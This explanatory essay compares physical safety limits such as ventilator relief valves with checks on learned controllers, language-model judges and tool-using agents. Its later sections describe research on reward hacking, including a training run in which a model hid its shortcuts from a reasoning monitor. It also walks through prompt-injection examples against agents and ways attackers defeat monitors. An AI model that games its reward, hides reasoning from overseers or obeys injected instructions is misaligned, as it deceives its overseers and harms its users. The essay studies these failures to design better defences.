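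The conditions favoured the design that shares information. The obstacles did not move, there was no other traffic, and lane and obstacle detection never failed together, which is the case in which sharing is dangerous. Each run also ended once the car had braked to a stop, so the results do not include the rear-end collisions that a needless stop could cause on a busy motorway.

The driving network in this simulator could not accept limits sent back by the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested that feedback part of Synergistic Simplex in another simulator with a different planner. The planner finished the route in 29 of 39 runs, succeeding when it began to change lanes before reaching the braking zone. Nobody has yet shown both directions of communication working in one car, real or simulated.

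### Learned insulin dosing in people

Insulin delivery is the closest of these cases to ventilation, because the patient depends on the machine and can be harmed by too much or too little treatment. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much can make them lose consciousness within hours, while too little damages the body more slowly. An automated system reads a glucose sensor and tells a pump how much insulin to give. Researchers judge such a system largely by the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

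In a University of Virginia (UVA) trial, 15 adults used two artificial pancreas systems in random order. One used a neural network to decide insulin doses, and the other used an established algorithm that plans doses with a model of the body. In UVA's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, Boris Kovatchev, who directs the university's diabetes technology centre, calls it the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas.

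*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review of the field, reports that the network kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the established algorithm, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was almost the same, at 1.9% for the network and 1.8% for the algorithm. The network's advantage was that it needed only a sixth of the computation, which matters for a device as small as a pump.

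A later version, AIDANET, uses a network small enough to run on existing pump hardware. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults spent a week with it and a week with their usual care. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care, and there were no serious adverse events. Time below range was 1.6% with AIDANET and 0.9% with usual care, a difference of about ten minutes a day. With six people, either difference could easily be due to chance.

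AIDANET's network imitates an existing algorithm, so engineers can compare the two dose by dose. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, reports that 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. The doses did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin would be most dangerous. The other 1% matters more for safety, because the 99% figure doesn't show how far off those doses could be. If a pump gives a dose every five minutes, about three doses a day would fall in that 1%.

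Running the original algorithm alongside the network would catch every large deviation, but it would use up the computing power that the network was meant to save. A fixed cap on each dose would need much less. It would not catch doses that are too small, though, or several slightly large doses in a row. To limit the latter, the pump would also need a cap on the total over several hours.

In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects when a person has eaten and delivers insulin for the meal. It detected 83.3% of meals, taking 26 minutes on average. Of the meals it reported, 16.6% had not happened. For someone who eats three times a day, that would mean about one missed meal and one false detection every two days. A cap on the meal dose would limit the harm from a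 false detection, but a low cap would leave a large real meal undertreated.

An insulin limit also has to act before the dose. A ventilator can relieve excess pressure in a fraction of a second by opening its outlet, but injected insulin can't be removed and keeps lowering glucose for hours. The limit must therefore account for insulin already active in the body instead of waiting for a low glucose reading.

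*A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* adds corrections of this kind to a learned controller and tests the system on simulated patients. The system steers doses towards a safe range and stops insulin when the glucose reading is too low. It uses only the past hour of glucose readings, so the controller and the corrections depend on the same sensor. If the true level is 60 mg/dL but the sensor reads 110, the controller may continue to give insulin and the corrections will not stop it.

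Larger trials should give better evidence. DecenTrialz, a clinical trial directory, describes a 40-person trial of AIDANET in adults with type 1 diabetes. UVA (2025) planned another trial to test a dosing feature trained by reinforcement learning. CenterWatch's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* listed that trial as recruiting in May 2025 and describes a comparison of AIDANET with and without the feature. This comparison can show whether the learned feature improves glucose control, but it tests the controller and its limits together, so a good result would not show how often a limit had prevented a bad dose.

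### Can a controller come to depend on its limit?

The networks for the pendulum, the rover and the delivery robot all finished training before limits were added. Nesti and colleagues suggest that engineers could also use their design to train a network on the real machine. The fallback would prevent most of the damage that trial and error can cause, but the network might learn to rely on being corrected. None of these experiments tested for this reliance, although a simple calculation shows why it would matter.

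Suppose training rewards a ventilator's controller for filling the reference lung to 35 cmH2O as fast as possible, and a filter stops the gas at that pressure. The controller could learn to command 100 L/min for one second and let the filter end the breath. It would earn the full reward, and the lung's pressure would never exceed the limit. If the filter then failed, the same command would put 1,667 mL into the lung and raise its pressure to 88 cmH2O.

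Relying on the limit would also invalidate the earlier argument for a shorter test, which assumed that the controller needs the limit less than once in 1,000 hours. A controller that relied on the limit for every breath would make it part of ordinary control, with no backup. At 20 breaths a minute, the controller would need the limit 1,200 times an hour. If the limit failed one time in 1,000, the patient would receive a dangerous breath about once an hour.

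Engineers could discourage this by subtracting reward whenever the filter changes a command. A small penalty may not outweigh the reward for a fast breath, while a large one could keep the controller so far from the limit that its breaths are too small. The engineers would therefore have to run the trained controller in a simulator with the filter off and count how often it breaks the limit.

Training without the limit is also risky, because the controller may respond badly when something first overrules it, as in the earlier example of the inhalation that never ends. A sensible test would run the controller with and without its limit, however it was trained.

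### How far the results carry

These systems were fairly easy to protect because a few measurements were enough to recognise danger, and the engineers already knew how to respond to it.

| System | What the limit checks | Fallback | Time between checks or readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Two angles and how fast they change | A standard balancing controller | 2 ms |
| Rover | Three distances | Slow down or stop | 100 ms |
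| Simulated car | Obstacles seen by lidar, and in one design the lane | Ease off or brake | 500 ms |
| Delivery robot | Distance from the path, heading and the path's curvature | Path-following rules | 50 ms |

The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which saved the unconscious student pilot described earlier, has the same features, though it guards against a human pilot's errors. It can detect the danger from the aircraft's height and motion, and levelling the wings and pulling up is almost always the right response.

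The rover and the simulated car have the easiest fallback, because they can stop. A ventilator for a paralysed patient is more like the pendulum, because its fallback has to keep working. The pendulum's engineers could describe the whole machine in a few equations and check their safe region by varying the numbers by 5%, but a patient's lungs can change by far more than that within minutes.

The number of successful runs in a simulator can also be misleading. If the delivery robot's 4,000 successful simulated runs were a fair sample of reality, we could be 95% confident that it would break the limit in fewer than one run in 1,300. But with the same look-ahead, the real robot broke it 27 times in 48 takeovers. The simulator left out wheel slip, so more simulated runs would not have helped.

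Real tests are more convincing than simulations, but there are usually few of them. The real robot had no violations in 70 takeovers with the longest look-ahead, which is still compatible with a failure in about one takeover in 24. For a ventilator, engineers could use simulation to narrow down the settings of a limit. They would then have to test those settings on physical artificial lungs with leaks, slow valves and sudden changes in stiffness, and even these tests would not reproduce everything a patient's lungs can do.

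## Where does the comparison fail for faults that are not mechanical?

The faults in those experiments, such as a reversed steering command or a shove to the pole, pushed the machine towards a limit that its sensors could detect. A relief valve likewise acts only on faults that raise the pressure. But a learned controller can also do harm without approaching a limit, and a learned monitor may miss the harm for the same reason that the controller caused it. Some of these problems also affect a spring-loaded valve, while others are a good reason to use one.

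### Harm inside the limits

In the 1990s, doctors commonly gave ventilated patients 10 to 15 mL of gas per kilogram of body weight in each breath. The ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, tested whether smaller breaths were safer for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome or a milder form of the same injury. It reported the results in *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000).

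| | Smaller breaths | Larger breaths |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size (mL per kg) | 6 | 12 |
| Highest plateau pressure allowed (cmH2O) | 30 | 50 |
| Average plateau pressure (cmH2O) | 25 | 33 |
| Died before going home breathing unaided | 31.0% | 39.8% |
| Average ventilator-free days in the first 28 | 12 | 10 |

The investigators stopped the trial after 861 patients because the difference in deaths was already clear. There was about one extra death for every 11 patients who received the larger breaths. If breath size made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred trials.

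A ventilator that delivers 12 mL/kg when set to do so is working correctly. For a 70 kg patient with the reference lung, that breath gives a plateau pressure of 47 cmH2O, as calculated earlier, and the smaller one gives 26, so a relief valve set at 80 cmH2O stays shut in both cases. Staff would also have had trouble noticing the harm, because a hospital with 100 such patients a year would expect about 40 deaths with the larger breaths and 31 with the smaller ones, and chance alone often shifts a count like that by five or more.

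Engineers can turn the finding into a tighter limit, such as a plateau pressure of 30 cmH2O, but this would only partly help. Plateau pressures in the larger-breath group had a standard deviation of 8 cmH2O, so if they followed a bell curve, about a third of those patients were already below 30, and the cap would not have changed their breaths. We can't tell from the trial's averages whether the larger breaths harmed these patients as well.

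A separate cap on volume per kilogram would cover them, but it depends on a height that somebody types in. Clinicians calculate a predicted body weight from sex and height, because lungs do not grow when a person gains fat. For a man 160 cm tall, the usual formula gives 57 kg. If a nurse enters 190 cm by mistake, the formula gives 84 kg, and a cap of 6 mL/kg then allows about 505 mL, which is almost 9 mL/kg for this patient.

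The larger problem is that engineers can't write a limit until someone has discovered the harm. An engineer who asked doctors in 1995 for a safe range would probably have heard that 12 mL/kg was normal. IntelliLung's permitted range, 3 to 12 mL/kg, still includes the breath size at which patients did worse in the trial. A learned controller might find new combinations of settings that are harmful in ways no trial has examined, and a limit based on current knowledge would allow them.

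Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents with Turner, has long argued that accidents can happen when every component works as designed, because of how the components interact or because a requirement was wrong from the start. In the earlier example of the endless inhalation, the patient cannot breathe out even though neither the controller nor the filter has failed. An engineer who imagined each component breaking in turn, as single-fault analysis encourages, could miss this.

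Designers can look for such interactions by asking what each command would do in each situation. This works for dangers that somebody can foresee by thinking carefully about the machine. It would not have revealed that a tidal volume of 12 mL/kg was too high, which took a randomised trial to show.

### Harm that no sensor measures

A threshold can only check something that is measured as a number. The safety layer that Bansal and colleagues built on guarantees that a car will detect a tall enough obstacle, but not that it will recognise what the obstacle is. The layer therefore treats a child and a cardboard box alike. It would also not respond to a red light, because a red light is not an obstacle. The car could enter a junction without breaking any limit until another vehicle appeared in its path.

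Some harm during ventilation can be measured but usually isn't. A pressure probe in the gullet can detect the extra lung stretch caused by a patient's own breathing effort, but most patients don't have one. Other harm can't be measured directly. A patient who is paralysed but awake and in pain cannot signal it, and the pressure, volume and oxygen readings may all be normal. Heart rate and blood pressure may rise, but they also rise for many other reasons.

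A simple limit set for the worst case can sometimes make up for a missing sensor. Suppose the total pressure stretching the reference lung should stay below 30 cmH2O, and the patient's muscles might contribute up to 10. A cap of 20 on airway pressure is then safe whatever the patient does. Under that cap, the breath can reach 500 mL if the patient makes the full effort, but only 300 mL, a quarter less than the ordinary breath, if the patient makes none. The car's safety layer involves the same kind of trade-off, because it brakes for boxes as well as children.

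Assuming the worst works only if some action is acceptable in every case. Braking on an empty road usually is. For paralysed patients, assuming the worst would mean giving all of them more sedatives and painkillers, which have their own dangers. No cautious threshold solves that problem, so somebody has to examine the patient.

Engineers could also train a model to infer the missing quantity from other signs, for example to estimate pain from heart rate and blood pressure. This might work well most of the time, but the limit would then depend on a learned component, which can make the same mistakes as the controller.

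### Programs that share mistakes

Mechanical parts of the same design usually wear out at different times, so one relief valve on a ward may stick while the others still open. A design fault in software, however, is present in every copy from the start. If 10,000 ventilators run the same network, any error it makes on a certain kind of lung will occur in all 10,000. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience from digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to design the second system differently.

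Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested how well that defence works for ordinary software. In multi-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

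Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes came mostly from parts of the problem that were hard for everyone. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. In the early analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities, so separating the teams by thousands of kilometres had not prevented these faults.

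A second version was still a large benefit for many purposes, but not enough for a safety case that relies on multiplying the two failure rates. By the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in a million, and an average pair failed together about 13 times, compared with about 0.4 if failures had been independent. The second program therefore covered 98% of the first one's failures, rather than the 99.95% expected under independence.

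Supporters of multi-version programming objected to the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating the experiment's methods and findings. They had acknowledged in their original conclusion that the result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions might still be reliable enough if engineers allowed for shared failures. The programs were also short, at most about 1,000 lines. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the shared failures.

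N-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems, partly because of its cost. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. How much those versions help depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

### Language models that share mistakes

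*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

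Many developers use language models to judge the output of other models, and some use a panel of judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The benchmark was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

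independent votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.5. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would almost certainly be right.

People also disagree when comparing sentences, so some of these errors may be matters of interpretation. But similar results appear on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it gives for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority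 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though almost every question was answered correctly by at least one model.

How much models' failures overlap varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 17 models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, but in a test of graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of the 130 questions. A second model can therefore be a useful check in one field and nearly useless in another, so a developer has to measure the overlap for the specific task.

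Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims. A pair is most dangerous when both models accept a false claim, because their agreement raises no alarm. If the two models accept a share p and a share q of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation r, then:

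both accept = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims (p) and the second accepts 5% (q). If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. Under one of their methods, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. At 0.36, both models accept 2.9% of false claims, and at 0.26, both accept 2.2%. Keeping the same family but making the first model as accurate as the second would lower this slightly further, to 2.0%.

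Their measurements are consistent with this. Using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity, they found that pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A developer should therefore look first for an accurate checker, and second for one from a different family.

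Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, both must have made a mistake. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, Gorbett and colleagues point out that the check cannot reveal the error, because the answers are consistent. The check finds the least in models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones developers would most like to use.

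A fixed pressure threshold has no training data, so it cannot share this kind of error with a network, but the people who choose the threshold can. Imagine a controller trained on hospital records from the 1990s, with a limit set by doctors from the same period. The controller would learn to give large breaths, and the doctors would set the limit high enough to allow them. The spring would be mechanically independent of the network, but its setting would reflect the same mistaken belief.

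### Whether AI safety methods fail independently

AI developers increasingly speak of defence in depth, which means using several imperfect protections together so that if one fails, another can hold. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how much this helps if the protections have the same weaknesses. In their example, ten methods each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they shared every weakness.

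One paper compared seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are easy to add to current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. These three share almost all their weaknesses. For instance, each could fail if a model learned early in training to behave well only to avoid correction, or if judging an answer turned out to be about as hard as producing it.

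Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is hiding its aims. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns linked to behaviour such as dishonesty. Dung and Mai list only one condition under which both methods clearly fail, when a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. That condition threatens six of the seven methods they compare. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, and it would probably be less capable than its competitors.

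The comparison is useful, but it shows only whether a condition could defeat a method, not how often two methods would fail together. A shared weakness that appears once in a thousand cases matters much less than one that appears every day. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect evidence to revise it.

They also left out monitoring and other controls that work from outside the model. They consider these controls promising additions because such controls differ so much from training methods. An independent limit belongs in this group because a failure of training does not spread to it.

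### Training against the check

A relief valve opens at the same pressure however long a controller has trained. But if a check influences training, the training rewards any behaviour that passes it, including bad behaviour that the check no longer detects.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which this seems to have happened. The problem was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of shortcuts. In this run, the training process had access to that reasoning and put direct pressure on it.

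In the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end:

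| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem grew. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

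Less direct training pressure can also make a model's written reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained openly available models with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The models still learned to take shortcuts, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

Other evidence suggests training does not always go this way. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for models that come to pursue whatever their grader rewards instead of the intended task. vigji tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

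Less frequent cheating helps because a monitor then has fewer cases to catch, but it does not make the monitor safe to train against. Given Google's result, a fall in cheating is most convincing when researchers measure it from what a model did rather than what it wrote.

Training cannot weaken the spring in a safety valve, but it can lead a controller to cause harm that the valve doesn't prevent. Suppose developers reward a ventilator's controller for lowering carbon dioxide quickly, and limit each breath to 400 mL and 35 cmH2O. The controller could double the breathing rate from 20 to 40 a minute. Every breath would still peak at 27 cmH2O in the reference lung, but the energy used to stretch the lung and hold it open, which researchers have linked to lung injury, would rise from about 12 joules a minute to 24. The developers would not have intended this increase, and neither limit would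 prevent it because both apply to each breath separately.

The natural remedy is to add another limit, in this case on the rate or on the energy per minute. The controller may then find another gap, but a ventilator has a limited number of gaps because it controls only a few quantities, such as pressure, flow, timing and oxygen. Engineers can bound each of these and some of their combinations. A system that acts through text has far more ways to reach a bad outcome, so closing the gaps one at a time is much harder.

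### Deliberate attack

Baxter has permanently withdrawn its Life2000 ventilator because of a security flaw. According to the FDA's *Recall Alert* (2025), someone with physical access to an unattended machine could change the treatment settings or read its data, and the ventilator might then fail to support the patient's breathing. Baxter found the problem in its own testing. It had reported no serious injuries or deaths by 10 April 2025.

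Past failures help predict future ones when the fault is a worn-out capacitor, but they are little help in judging the risk from a flaw that nobody has yet tried to exploit. The count of failures from such a flaw can stay at zero until somebody tries.

Attacks also upset the arithmetic of independent layers. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous input in 1,000. If inputs arrive at random, the monitor catches 99.9% of the dangerous ones. An attacker can instead keep trying. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has got through is:

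1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

An attacker who learns from each failed attempt needs fewer attempts, and one who owns a copy of the device can test inputs on it in private, then use only the one that works. Adding a second layer that also misses one in a thousand does not reduce the risk to one in a million, because the attacker can look for an input that defeats both layers, or disable one before attacking the other.

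Learned monitors are also vulnerable to small changes in their input. Bansal and colleagues cite work in which a change to a single pixel, too small for a person to notice, drastically altered a network's output. A relief valve responds only to pressure, so no pattern in the data can change when it opens.

A remote attacker also cannot tamper with a spring, because it has no software or network connection. A person in the room can still defeat it by turning the knob on an adjustable valve or blocking the outlet. Someone alone with a ventilated patient could just as easily pull out the breathing tube, but a disconnected tube usually sets off an alarm at once, while a changed setting may look like a doctor's decision.

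An attacker can also cause harm without exceeding the limits. Suppose the ventilator delivers 20 cmH2O above PEEP, which gives the reference lung 400 mL per breath. If the attacker lowers that setting to 5, each breath shrinks to 100 mL, less than the 150 mL airway volume assumed in the earlier example. The patient would slowly suffocate while the relief valve stayed shut. A low-volume alarm would reveal the problem, unless the attacker could change the alarm from the same screen.

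Designers can't estimate how often an attack will happen, so they have to ask what an attacker could reach. A fixed valve helps because, if it is intact and wide enough, it should keep pressure at the valve close to 80 cmH2O whether the excess pressure comes from a worn part, a software error or an attacker.

### Which differences defeat a physical limit

| Difference from a mechanical fault | Effect on a relief valve | Effect on a learned monitor |
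|---|---|---|
| Harm inside the limits | Narrows what it covers | May detect harm that its training data include |
| Harm that no sensor measures | Defeats it, unless a cautious substitute exists | Can only infer the harm from other signs |
| Shared mistakes | Reach it only through its setting or a manufacturing defect | Weaken it directly |
| Training against the check | Leaves it intact, but the controller may find harm it does not cover | Can defeat it if its verdict affects training |
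| Deliberate attack | Defeats it only if the attacker can reach the valve | Can defeat it remotely, or with a specially made input |

The valve fails completely only against unmeasured harm and tampering by hand. Harm inside the limits is probably the more common problem for ventilators, since a controller makes thousands of ordinary decisions for each one that could burst a lung. A learned monitor could help detect this harm, because a pattern of slightly oversized breaths is easier to recognise from a whole day's data than from one pressure reading.

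That monitor would have weaknesses that the valve lacks, so it should supplement the valve and never replace it. The hospital should be able to switch the monitor off without losing the fixed limits. The developers should also avoid training the controller on the monitor's outputs, and measure on real cases how often the monitor and the controller are wrong together.

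## Can AI agents that act through text and code be given such limits?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it browse the web, run code, send messages or spend money. A relief valve can protect a patient from overfilled breaths because they all raise airway pressure, whatever the cause. An agent's mistakes have no such measurable quantity in common. For example, an email that gives away a password can be as short as one that confirms a meeting, and take no more electricity to write.

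Shi, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *Progent* that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. A payment request, for example, names a payee and an amount. An ordinary program can check both against a list before any money moves, without interpreting the model's reasoning.

### What a fixed mechanism can limit

| Quantity | What enforces the limit | Harm that remains possible |
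|---|---|---|
| Payments | The bank | The agent buys the wrong thing |
| Payees | The bank | An approved shop overcharges |
| Network destinations | A firewall | The agent posts private data on an approved site |
| File permissions | The operating system | The agent ruins a file it may edit |
| Rate of actions | A counter between the agent and its tools | A single action does the damage |
| Computing time | The operating system | A program deletes the records in its first second |
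| Electric power | A circuit breaker | Earlier actions keep their effects |

These mechanisms don't interpret language, so no wording can change what they allow. Several are useful mainly because they give people time to intervene. If an agent limited to ten emails an hour goes wrong at six on Friday evening, it can still send 630 before the office opens at nine on Monday, but without the limit it might send that many in a minute.

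Such limits cannot prevent deception or bad advice. *Containment Verification* (2026) sets out a way to prove that the software around a model enforces its limits, but the proofs cover only rules about the type of action, its details and the state of the system. An honest email and a deceptive one can have the same recipient, length and attachments, so these rules would treat them alike. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that change only what an agent writes.

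Flawed code is a harder case because it can pass its tests, even if a fixed rule requires them. Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates breath size from a patient's height, but mistakenly uses the men's formula for everyone. If the tests include only men, the program will pass them all and then give a woman 160 cm tall breaths about 9% too large. Limits on files or payments would not reveal the error, but a rule that kept new code on one ward for its first month would reduce the number of patients affected.

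### A purchasing agent with $200 a day

Suppose a family caring for a relative on a home ventilator lets an agent order filters and tubing. The agent can pay only from one account. The bank refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $200 and any payment to a company not on a list of five suppliers.

| What goes wrong | Most the family can lose | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
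| The agent buys useless goods | $200 a day | The cap |
| A stranger sends a false invoice | Nothing | The list of payees |
| A fraudster sells through a marketplace on the list | $200 a day | The cap |
| The agent has goods delivered to a thief's address | $200 a day | The cap |
| The agent signs a two-year contract with a supplier | The price of the contract | Nothing at the bank |
| The agent emails the patient's medical records to a stranger | No fixed maximum | Nothing at the bank |
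| The agent doesn't order the filters | No fixed maximum | Nothing at the bank |

With a limit of $200 a day, the total loss depends on how soon somebody notices. The agent can waste $1,400 if the family checks the account once a week, and $6,000 if they check every 30 days. The bank should also apply the limit to any 24-hour period, because if the count restarts at midnight, the agent can spend $200 just before and $200 just after.

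The bank can refuse payments under the contract, but the family may still owe the money. The missing filters are a failure to act, like a ventilator that stops delivering breaths. Spending stays at zero, which is within the cap, while the patient goes without a part that may cost less than $20.

The cap can also cause harm when the agent is working properly. If the patient urgently needs a replacement part that costs $260, the bank will refuse the order. Raising the cap to $300 would allow the order but increase the possible weekly loss to $2,100. It might be better to keep the cap at $200 and let a family member approve a larger payment by phone.

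A bank meets most of the independence checklist given earlier, because it has its own computers, records and power supply. The weak point is who can change the settings. If the agent can read the family's email, and the bank lets customers raise the cap through an emailed link, the agent or anyone who has taken control of it can raise the agent's cap.

The cap limits each family's loss, but agents built on the same model can make the same mistake. If one misleading web page fools 10,000 families' agents on the same day, the families together could lose $2 million. A bank or supplier would need to limit the combined total to prevent that.

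### Rules outside the model

Developers could instead write the $200 limit into the agent's instructions, which takes almost no work. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compares the two approaches for restricting which tools an agent can use. With no filter, three models made unauthorised calls at rates between 48.5% and 68.5%. The strongest instructions listed the permitted tools and prohibited the rest, but failed to block up to 37% of adversarial attempts. A separate program between the agent and its tools reduced unauthorised calls to zero. That program would still fail if an attacker stole the key that certifies the agent's identity, or if the agent passed its task to another agent with wider permissions.

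Grosvenor and colleagues define controllability in the same spirit, as a check that can refuse an action, rather than an instruction to be careful.

The attacks in these tests are mostly prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. A fixed list of permitted tools doesn't fit every task, because an agent may need to send email for one job but not for the next. Progent, the system from Shi and colleagues, therefore has a language model write rules for each task, and an ordinary program enforces them.

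In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, to be posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes wider rules that permit reading 20 emails and posting to Slack. One of the 20 contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the program blocks the attempt, and the agent then posts the summary.

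An injected instruction could also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether each new set of rules would allow anything the old set did not. Narrower rules take effect automatically, while wider ones need a person's approval. Only 6% of the changes were wider, so that person would have few requests to answer.

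Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents remained about as useful as before. These figures are for a careless user who approves every request to widen the rules. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

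Progent enforces its rules independently of the agent, but the rules themselves partly depend on learned models, as if a neural network chose the pressure at which a working relief valve opens. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. A family that sets its own $200 cap doesn't rely on a model for that limit, but it can't write new rules for every errand.

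People also write bad rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, warns that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong or incomplete. It recommends test scenarios from people who did not write the rules, and mutation tests, in which engineers deliberately put an error in a rule to see whether the tests catch the error.

Another design enforces the limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), the agent runs in a sealed compartment with a separate channel to each function it may use. The tests include a script that simulates an attacker in full control of the agent, which is the right assumption for a safety limit. However, the permissions came from the benchmark's solution to each task. Real users don't have these solutions, so they would probably grant more permissions than the task requires.

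### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

A rule that allows payments to a supplier allows them whether the family asked for the purchase or a web page instructed the agent to make it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design's three parts. Suppose the family asks for the cheapest filters that fit their machine.

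1. A planning model reads only the family's request. It writes a short program that fetches the suppliers' pages, extracts the prices, picks the lowest and pays.
2. A second model reads the pages and extracts the prices. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and can check those labels before every tool call.

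If a supplier's page contains a hidden instruction to email the family's records to a stranger, the agent doesn't send the email, because the planning model never reads the page and its program includes no such step. The page can still mislead the second model about the price, so that the supplier gets the order. The labels help in some of these cases. For example, they let the family forbid payments to any account number that came from a web page.

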